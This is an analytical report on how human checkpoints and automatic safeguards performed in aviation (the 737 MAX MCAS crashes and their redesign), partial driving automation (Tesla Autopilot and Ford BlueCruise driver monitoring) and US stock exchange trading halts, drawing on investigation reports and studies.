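About a month after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The estimate was for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the US House committee that released the analysis, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer. He asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX as soon as it had this result.

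The forecast implied little danger in the short run. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 45 years, 15.4 accidents amount to about one per 14,000 aircraft-years. Airlines then had fewer than 400 MAXs, so the chance of another crash in the next 132 days would have been about 1%. (It would be somewhat higher if not all 4,800 aircraft were in service for the full 45 years.) The second crash came 132 days after the first. This could have been very bad luck, but the FAA had more likely underestimated the risk.

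### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, the left angle sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa, and its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, thinks a bird probably hit the sensor. The captain's column began to shake. He engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected after about half a minute. By then the flaps were retracting, and when they were fully up, MCAS activated.

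MCAS pushed the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. The captain pulled back on the column with about 90 pounds of force, but used the switches on the control wheel for only two seconds, which undid little of the movement. When MCAS activated again, he used the switches for nine seconds and reversed the second movement, but not the first. About 38 seconds after the first activation, the first officer suggested the cutout switches, which were the right remedy, and the captain agreed.

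The switches worked, and when MCAS issued another command five seconds later, the stabiliser did not move. But it was still in a strongly nose-down position, and the pilots could no longer move it electrically. They had to keep pulling on the column, at times with more than 100 pounds of force. The engines were still at take-off power, so the aircraft kept accelerating, and the increasing force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn.

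The FAA had mentioned this difficulty in a note at the end of its instructions, which said that pilots could use the electric switches to relieve the force on the column before using the cutout switches. The order was critical, but the FAA presented the first step as optional and the second as mandatory.

After about two and a half minutes, the crew apparently turned the motor back on, probably to get electric control of the stabiliser. They made two very short corrections. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into a dive and did not recover. All 157 people on board died.

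The formula in the first section assumes that the checker fixes every error it catches. This crew caught the error, chose the right switches and still crashed. For a system that can do irreversible damage within a minute or two, the useful measure is how often people recover in time, which may be much less often than they detect the error. Automation bias explains little here, because both crews that crashed tried to counter MCAS from its first activation.

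### Was it the pilots' fault?

Investigators from three countries disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew's actions mattered. The Ethiopian investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause and, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), blamed Boeing alone.

The BEA thought the account should also include the crew's mistakes, especially those made before MCAS activated. The pilots did not follow the stall procedure when the control column shook, nor did they follow the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, although the procedure called for disengaging it, and the crew never reduced engine power. The agency concluded that they had most probably not seen the messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer had flown only 300 hours and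 seemed overwhelmed.

The NTSB took a similar view. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* describes the separate comments from the NTSB and BEA as highly unusual. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had helped cause the crash, but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the emergency properly.

The BEA also criticised the airline for sending pilots the new instructions through an electronic document system that gave it no way of knowing whether they had read or understood them. Of all the steps in this sequence, this one came closest to a rubber stamp, since the FAA and the airline could both show that the instructions had gone out. Judging by his suggestion, the first officer probably knew the main point, but he may well have missed the note about relieving the forces first.

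The French and American criticisms seem right, since a crew that had reduced power early and fully corrected the stabiliser before cutting off the motor would probably have survived. But the directive was still inadequate as a safety measure, because some crews will always be inexperienced, startled or badly coordinated, and a checkpoint that works only for the others will sometimes fail. How well the pilots performed matters much less for deciding whether instructions were enough than for deciding who was at fault.

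### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. The FAA proposed replacing the 2018 directive in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), saying that "final corrective action is necessary". The order it issued in November (FAA, 2020) requires new flight-control and display software, changes to the stabiliser's wiring, a test of the angle sensors and revised crew procedures.

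The new software compares both angle sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree by too much. This would have prevented the first activation on both fatal flights. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, so it no longer starts again after the pilot corrects it. It also can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't control the nose with the column alone. The last two changes are hard limits on the software that also make crew mistakes less dangerous.

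The redesign kept the human checkpoint. Pilots now learn about MCAS and practise handling its failure in a simulator before they fly the MAX, and they still have the cutout switches. But they no longer have to counter repeated nose-down commands from the software.

Airlines made several million flights with the MAX between its return to service in late 2020 and the middle of 2025, without a fatal crash. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of one in flight, but the cause was a manufacturing fault unrelated to MCAS, so it does not count as a recurrence.

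These flights strongly suggest that the MAX became safer. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites rough industry estimates of two crashes per million flights for the MAX before its grounding, compared with one per ten million for the previous model. By the rule of three, 1.5 million flights without a fatal crash are enough to reject the old MAX rate, but showing that the MAX is as safe as its predecessor would take 30 million such flights. The new design is a stronger reason to expect no repeat of the two crashes, because one faulty sensor can no longer set off the same chain of events.

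### What can two crashes settle?

This case separates the effect of a human checkpoint from that of a redesign unusually clearly, because between the two crashes the FAA changed the pilots' instructions but not the software. Within about four months, the same kind of sensor fault caused the same kind of crash, so the instructions alone were not enough to prevent a recurrence.

The instructions may still have helped. Only one crew is publicly known to have faced the fault after receiving them. Even if the instructions had raised the chance of recovery to 80%, one crew in five would still have crashed, and this could have been that crew. Before the directive, one of two crews recovered, which is also too small a sample for a comparison. To measure the effect, the FAA would have needed to test many crews in a simulator with the complete set of alarms, some with the new instructions and some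 without.

The effect of the redesign is also hard to separate from that of the training that came with it. The MAX is an extreme case to use in a general argument about human checks, because the pilots had so little time and the software kept undoing their corrections, whereas someone reviewing a document can stop and think.

### How well pilots check each other on ordinary flights

Accidents are too rare to give a detection rate, but smaller errors are common on ordinary flights. For the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman observed 60 flights at three airlines from the spare cockpit seat. He recorded every departure from official procedures, including skipped checklist items and failures to call out "one thousand to go" before reaching the target altitude.

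He counted 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. The pilots caught and corrected, or at least discussed, only 18% of them. The rate depended heavily on the kind of deviation:

| Kind of deviation | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures, such as setting up the aircraft's systems | 314 | 35% |
| Checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring, such as callouts and verification | 391 | 6% |

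Pilots caught 25 of 33 failures of coordination with air traffic control, where a controller can also notice the problem, but only one of 113 skipped verifications. A skipped check usually has no visible result, so little alerts the other pilot to it.

The 18% figure makes airline crews sound worse than they are. They performed the great majority of steps correctly, and some deviations may have been sensible. In a sample of about half the flights, 89% of deviations had no discernible consequence beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Dismukes and Berman cite higher rates from other studies, 36% for errors observed on other airline flights and 63% in a flight simulator. They suggest that their own figure is lower partly because they recorded even trivial deviations. The gap is also a reason for caution about simulator results, since real flights have more interruptions and pressure.

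These figures measure how well pilots check each other, not how well they supervise software, but they show how a routine safeguard can weaken without causing an accident. Pilots omitted required callouts eleven times on approaches where the aircraft was not properly stabilised for landing, and eight of those approaches were still unstable after the point by which the crew should have corrected them.

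Rank seems to matter too. Captains caught 28% of the flying pilot's deviations when monitoring, compared with 12% for first officers. Dismukes and Berman suggest that first officers may hesitate to keep pointing out small lapses for fear of making the cockpit tense, and recommend finding ways to encourage them to speak up.

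## Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise: systems that watch the driver

Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are forms of partial driving automation. The car steers within its lane and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over whenever the car fails to handle something. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

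The driver is a human checkpoint while the system is on. Unlike airline pilots, most drivers get no training for this role, and it is hard to keep watching a system that rarely fails. After crashes in which drivers had stopped watching, a common response has been to make the car monitor the driver more closely.

### How a car monitors its driver

A *driver monitoring system* can't measure attention directly, so it measures behaviour that usually goes with attention. Many systems use a sensor to detect small turning forces on the steering wheel, which are a weak sign that the driver is holding it. In 2016 a Tesla hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in the first fatal partial automation crash that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles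 Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

Newer systems also have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head. In the first version of BlueCruise, the car warns a driver who looks away from the road for five straight seconds. If the driver keeps looking away, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or stops. On certain mapped highways, Ford lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and the car then relies on the camera alone to monitor the driver.

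### Tesla's recall of two million cars

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had been investigating Autopilot and had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

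The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

1. Drivers can choose to turn Autopilot on with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, a driver who turns the wheel by accident switches off the cruise control as well as the automatic steering. The car then slows down noticeably, which makes it clearer that the driver is back in control.
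2. The car monitors drivers more strictly as it approaches traffic lights and similar controls off the highway.
3. It also monitors them more closely just after they turn Autopilot on.
4. Drivers lose Autopilot for a week if the car has to shut it off three or five times because they were inattentive. The number depends on whether the car has a working cabin camera.
5. In the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings have larger text and appear higher on the screen.

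The week-long suspension is a hard limit on the driver. The other changes are mostly meant to make the driver better at checking Autopilot, and none of them makes Autopilot better at detecting obstacles.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. By then it had counted 20 crashes in cars with the update. Nine cars hit something in their path, and six lost control on slippery roads. In the other five crashes, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control kept running.

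In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA also found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update after sale. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could switch it off again while driving.

The single-pull setting addresses crashes in which the driver cancels the steering by accident. The five crashes of this kind are evidence against making the setting optional, but they are evidence against the setting itself only if the drivers had switched it on. Closer monitoring might prevent some of the nine collisions, but it would do less to prevent skidding crashes. Tesla had released a separate update to reduce those, and NHTSA asked why it was not part of the recall.

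Twenty crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash, but calculating a crash rate requires mileage. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. These figures would allow a fairer comparison, although owners who install updates promptly may also drive more carefully.

### How drivers adapt to warnings

Closer monitoring can change what drivers do without making them more attentive. For *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while the researchers filmed them and recorded every warning.

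These cars monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. The car first flashed a blue light and showed an icon and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds. If the driver still did not respond, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Their behaviour changed over the month:

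| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial warnings per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of an initial warning | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers ended the warnings sooner and let far fewer of them escalate. But between the first week and the fourth, the share of time they spent on other activities, such as using a phone or eating, rose by nine percentage points in the period from ten seconds before a warning to ten seconds after it. In the same period around warnings, the share of time they spent looking away from the road and the screen also rose by nine points, and the share with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 points.

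On a favourable reading, the warnings worked, because drivers had fewer lapses of attention long enough for the warnings to escalate, and long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. Alexandra Mueller, the lead author, described escalating reminders as "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior" in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

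A less favourable reading is that the drivers learned how long they could do something else before the consequences became unpleasant. David Harkey, the institute's president, pointed out that people learn to nudge the wheel if the system accepts a nudge as proof of attention. Some drivers nudged it with a knee. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended in the fourth week than in the first.

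Both readings fit the data, because the study measured behaviour around warnings, not crashes. It also had no comparison group, and the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Still, the less favourable reading explains more of the changes. Drivers who had simply become more attentive would not have taken their hands off the wheel more often. The drivers in the study also took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both the first week and the fourth.

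By a rough calculation from the table, the rate of warnings that began with both hands off the wheel more than tripled. Escalated warnings fell by 64%, so a manufacturer that looked only at those might conclude that its drivers had become much safer. The count of initial warnings is also hard to interpret, because in about half of them the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

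Lockouts are more drastic, and they became rarer over the month. But 12 of the 16 lockouts came from one driver, so the study can't show how well they work in general. Three of the four drivers who had a lockout tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. All the driving took place before Tesla's recall, with software from 2021 and 2022, so the results don't show how drivers respond to the newer rules.

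### San Antonio: one second of attention in five

Ford's camera tracks where the driver is looking, so it avoids some of the weaknesses of a steering sensor. But in February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a highway at night. The road was straight and lit, and the driver of an approaching Ford could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had noticed it in time to change lanes. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

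He therefore looked at the road for one second in total, and the camera system still classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the five-second timer, so in principle a driver could look elsewhere about 96% of the time without triggering a warning.

Such short glances are a poor way to detect a rare hazard. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people briefly saw driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A stopped car is harder to recognise from a glimpse than something swerving into the lane, because the driver has to notice that the gap is closing too quickly.

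The system did warn the San Antonio driver twice, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He evidently looked up after the second warning but soon returned to the screen. As with the Autopilot drivers, a warning could interrupt the distraction but did not keep it from resuming.

### Philadelphia: looking ahead at a phone

The driver in the Philadelphia crash was looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, according to the camera system. But a picture from the same camera showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB also estimated that her blood alcohol was roughly twice the level at which state law presumes impairment. The car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

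Investigators later ran what was in effect a seeded error test of the monitoring system in a parked Mach-E. A man held a phone in the same position and looked straight at it. The system wrongly recorded that he was looking at the road, whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers, who had relied too much on the automation, and blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol as well. It also criticised Ford's monitoring, and recommended that new Fords warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and give warnings soon enough to keep lapses in attention short. Both cars had BlueCruise 1.0, the latest version available for them at the time, so the crashes can't show whether later software works better.

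### Would stricter monitoring help?

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already has stricter standards. It gives its top ratings only to cars that monitor drivers' eyes. To meet its requirements, a car must warn drivers when they look away for three seconds, and when short glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. A driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The car must also detect phone use, including use of a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

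These rules would close the loopholes that mattered in the two Ford crashes, but they might not have prevented either crash. If the San Antonio driver never looked at the road for two full seconds between his two long lapses, the ten-second rule would have called for a warning about eight seconds before the crash. If he did look for that long, the count would have restarted and might have reached only nine seconds when he hit the Honda, too few to trigger a warning. An earlier warning would have helped only if he had then kept his eyes on the road.

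Evidence from ordinary driving is mixed. IIHS describes another study with MIT, in which 29 people drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. The groups who drove it before Volvo updated its attention reminders became more distracted as the month went on. Drivers with the new reminders did not, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had also recruited these drivers differently from the earlier groups, so they could not tell whether the update had made any difference.

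Another approach is to give the driver more to do. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when the car let them share the steering and did not hold the centre of the lane perfectly. This works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and it makes the automation feel less capable. In another study it cites, newer systems that steered for longer without interruption led drivers to do far more non-driving tasks than older systems from the same manufacturer.

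### Changes that act on the car

A monitor can help only if the driver responds, but a change to the car's own behaviour can also help an inattentive driver. Both Fords had automatic emergency braking, and neither driver had switched it off. In Philadelphia, the car's sensors detected the stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and the confidence level of that detection was too low to trigger the brakes.

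Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to recognise a stationary car at night and at such speeds. Above 65 mph, its cruise control also does not slow down for a vehicle it has never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, which could cause a crash behind the car. It said its balance of the risks was consistent with the industry's. But the owner's manual does not specifically mention the 65 mph cut-off, so a driver could read all of it without learning about one of the main hazards to watch for.

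A new US standard requires stronger emergency braking in most new cars from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least start braking at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if a car going 74 mph braked as hard, and from the same distance, as one that just managed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit at about 39 mph. Slowing to that speed before impact would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%, according to one analysis of rear-end crashes. The standard doesn't guarantee this reduction, because it doesn't limit the impact speed of cars travelling faster than 62 mph.

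Limiting speed would also have helped in Philadelphia. BlueCruise works without Ford's speed limit assistance, and drivers who use that feature can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB recommended tighter speed tolerances in new cars and asked Ford to stop drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on. Ford already blocks hands-free mode except on approved highways, a restriction the agency praised.

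Unexpected braking by Teslas is another problem that a manufacturer can address in software without relying on drivers to pay more attention. NHTSA closed its investigation of this problem in July 2026 after complaints fell. That is encouraging, but complaints are a rough measure, and unnecessary braking can fall simply because a car brakes less readily. Judging whether such a change makes driving safer overall would also require knowing whether the car misses more real obstacles.

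The evidence that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes is stronger than the evidence for partial automation. The NTSB cites several studies in which emergency braking and collision warnings reduced crashes. But when IIHS studied cars from two manufacturers, those with partial automation did not crash less than similar cars with only crash avoidance features. The institute concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

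### Missing crashes and missing miles

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and no manufacturer other than Tesla had filed more than 99.

The number of reports depends partly on how hard a manufacturer looks for crashes, so Teslas do not necessarily have 70 times as many such crashes as Fords. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars sent automatically, while Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect crashes and did not transmit whether the airbags had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

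The cars also lose evidence about known crashes. The main BlueCruise recorder in the San Antonio car saved nothing about the crash, and the one in the Philadelphia car saved only the last two seconds before impact. Investigators needed Ford's help to extract the data, and US rules did not require Ford to record how BlueCruise was working. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

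The NTSB had asked for better data in 2017, after the Williston crash. It wanted the Department of Transportation to define what cars should record, and NHTSA to require manufacturers to record it in a standard way and to report crashes and miles driven with the automation on. NHTSA's reporting order met part of this request. In 2024 the government planned to propose new recording rules, but it dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed its old recommendations, judging the response to them unacceptable, and replaced them with a new one.

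The new recommendation covers warnings, faults and whether the automation was on, but it does not mention mileage. If NHTSA adopted it in full, investigators could learn much more about each crash, but the public still could not calculate these systems' crash rate per mile or tell whether a recall had reduced it.

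## Stock exchanges: automatic trading halts after the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes. After this "flash crash", regulators and exchanges relied mainly on automatic halts, which pause trading when prices move too far or too fast.

In an automatic trading halt, a machine stops trading, and people then have some time to work out what is wrong. This reverses the usual order of a human checkpoint, in which a person, such as a pilot or driver, has to notice that an automated system is failing and then stop it.

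### The crash of 6 May 2010

Economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator (Chilton, 2010). An investment firm then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion.

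WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, it would sell 9,000 in the next. If panic doubled the volume, it would sell 18,000.

The fall spread from futures to shares. By 2:45 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 9%. About 14% of securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 p.m. prices, and some traded at one cent, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the US exchanges wrote with six advisers from trading and investment firms.

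The United States already had market-wide halts, which the exchanges introduced after the crash of October 1987. But the halt with the lowest threshold required a 10% fall in the Dow and did not apply after 2:30 p.m., and the 2010 plunge began at 2:32.

The futures exchange had a working safeguard. At about 2:45 p.m. its software paused trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for anyone to find out why a market is falling, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by interrupting the stream of automated orders.

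### The reforms

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, banned *stub quotes*. These were offers to trade at absurd prices, such as one cent, which some firms posted only because they were required to quote a price. Because of these quotes, a share could sell for a cent when other buyers disappeared.

The exchanges also introduced *single-stock circuit breakers*, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. These reacted to trades that had already happened, so one mistaken trade could halt a stock that was otherwise trading normally. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called *limit up-limit down*, which blocks trades at extreme prices.

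On the same day, the SEC approved new market-wide halts. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

The exchanges have repeatedly moved the thresholds for trading halts in response to the latest incident. In October 1997, trading paused after the market fell only 4.5%, and closed for the day when the fall reached about 7%. The industry judged this too sensitive and raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. The fall in the 2010 flash crash stayed just short of 10%, so the industry lowered the thresholds again.

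### How limit up-limit down works

Suppose that shares in a large company have been trading at around $100, and a faulty algorithm starts selling huge numbers of them.

1. **Reference price.** Computers calculate the average price over the previous five minutes, which is $100.
2. **Price band.** For large companies, the band normally extends 5% either side of the reference price, so it runs from $95 to $105. Exchanges cannot carry out trades outside it.
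3. **Limit state.** The algorithm's orders use up the buyers above $95. Sellers are now offering shares at $95, and nobody wants them. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues.
4. **Pause.** Otherwise, trading in the stock stops on every US exchange for at least five minutes.
5. **Reopening auction.** The exchange that lists the stock collects orders and looks for a single price at which as many shares as possible can trade. If that price is $98, it becomes the new reference price, and the band moves to $93.10–$102.90.

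The band is a hard limit that prevents a sale at one cent even if nobody intervenes. The pause depends more on people. The firm with the faulty algorithm can switch it off and cancel its orders, while other traders can check for bad news about the company and decide whether $95 is a bargain. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), firms called designated market makers can also run difficult auctions by hand, which NYSE's *Q1 2021 Options Review* (2021) describes as adding human judgement.

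The mechanism responds to the speed of a fall, so a stock that steadily lost 4% every five minutes would be down by about a third after 50 minutes without ever reaching the band, because the reference price would fall with it. The band also does little to stop bad trades at ordinary prices. Preventing those depends on controls inside trading firms such as Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in 2012 because of its software.

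### August 2015: over a thousand halts in one day

The first severe test came on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy caused a worldwide sell-off. The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. The other 220 were in ordinary stocks and other securities.

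The affected products therefore had more than three halts each on average, so a pause and an auction often failed to settle the price. But about 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders profit from any gap. If the fund is cheaper than those shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them. But nearly half of the shares the funds held did not start trading at the NYSE's normal opening time. The TRADE reports that the SEC's study highlighted the exchange's manual openings, in which people tried to make sense of unpredictable prices.

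Careful human work on individual stocks thus made it harder to price the funds. Traders who could not value or hedge a fund had good reason to stop buying it. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, as SEC chair Mary Jo White acknowledged in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. While a fund was paused, traders could not close the gap by buying it, and when it reopened at too low a price, the rebound could trigger another halt.

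Late openings cannot be the whole explanation. The price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks opened on time.

Fund companies, traders and exchanges broadly agreed that the rules needed to change but not on how, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. The exchanges eventually made several changes. Other exchanges now wait for the listing exchange to reopen a stock before they resume trading it. If a stock opens without a trade, its first price band can be based on the previous day's close. Exchanges also limit the price in reopening auctions. If an auction would produce a price outside the limits, the exchange extends the pause and widens the limits, which gives buyers more time to arrive.

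In March 2020, two exchanges already had these extensions for funds and Nasdaq did not, so the MWCB Working Group could compare funds with and without them. Funds with the extensions were less likely to be paused again within five or 30 minutes of reopening. The exchanges list different funds, which could explain part of the difference, but this comparison is better evidence than a count of halts before and after the change.

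### March 2020: four market-wide halts

As the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold four times in eight trading days:

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The market fell further after the halts on all four days. A halt is supposed to keep the market orderly while prices adjust, so it should not have prevented those falls if investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less.

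By that standard, the halts went fairly well. All of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. This was true even on 16 March, when the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the stocks had held an opening auction.

Staff at the futures exchange still had to stop trading manually after learning of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The automatic parts of the system also had gaps, and options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the market's reporting system after the halts began.

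The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence was that quoted prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed. In its conclusions, the group compares volatility after the halts to that of January, before the crisis. But in its own analysis, only the funds came close to January's level, while the rest of the market settled at about the level of the other turbulent days that spring.

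Regression to the mean also makes the halts hard to evaluate, because they come at extreme moments, which tend to pass anyway. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that returns stabilised and prices became more informative after the March 2020 halts. Both evaluations come from the industry that runs the halts, and neither includes a comparison with what would have happened that month without them.

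### January 2023: halts around the wrong prices

A price band works properly only if its reference price is sound. On 24 January 2023, the NYSE skipped the opening auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities, and many of the day's first bands were based on bad prices. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), a settlement order with a $9 million penalty, explains how this happened.

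The evening before, staff had switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. Afterwards they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. An automated check then failed, both because the maintenance was incomplete and because the backup was still on. Staff thought of only the first reason and marked the check as resolved without investigating fully or asking a supervisor.

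During the night the backup sent quotes with a price and quantity of zero. Staff discovered that both systems were running, shut down the backup and restarted the main one. But the exchange's data system had kept a record that the 2,824 securities had already received quotes that day. The main system therefore treated their auctions as complete and went straight to ordinary trading at 9:30 a.m.

Without an auction, the first trades matched whatever orders were left. In 84 securities, the resulting prices were far enough from those elsewhere to trigger limit up-limit down pauses almost immediately. One company's shares swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. The exchange later cancelled more than 4,000 trades and paid members over $5.77 million for losses.

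The pauses served as a warning, but staff misread it at first. They confirmed that quotes had stayed at the bands long enough to justify each pause, but did not find out why the bands were in the wrong place. At 9:48 the exchange announced "STATUS: NORMAL". Staff did not discover the missing auctions until 10:09, while they were still looking into the pauses.

The exchange responded by adding another human checkpoint: a second person must now approve before staff can mark a failed check as resolved. It also added a separate automated check for whether a backup is running, began monitoring whether each auction has taken place, and reprogrammed the main system to keep its own record of auctions.

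The technical changes address this failure much more directly than the second approval does. The staff had a plausible explanation for the failed check, and a second approver might well have accepted it. If the exchange never skips its auctions this way again, the approval rule will probably have contributed little.

Incorrect price bands caused problems again in June 2024. A fault in the shared data system that publishes the bands led to trading halts in dozens of stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade for $185.

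### Do halts pull prices towards the limit?

If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it starts, which could help push the price down to the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the *magnet effect* because the threshold seems to attract the price.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with a trading halt. An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares can normally sell some if prices fall, but can't do so during a halt and therefore has to sell before it begins. As the price nears the threshold that triggers a halt, such investors sell to more pessimistic ones, and the price falls further. In the model, volatility and trading rise sharply near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The researchers found support for these predictions in market data. They also found that a halt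 can leave investors better or worse off overall.

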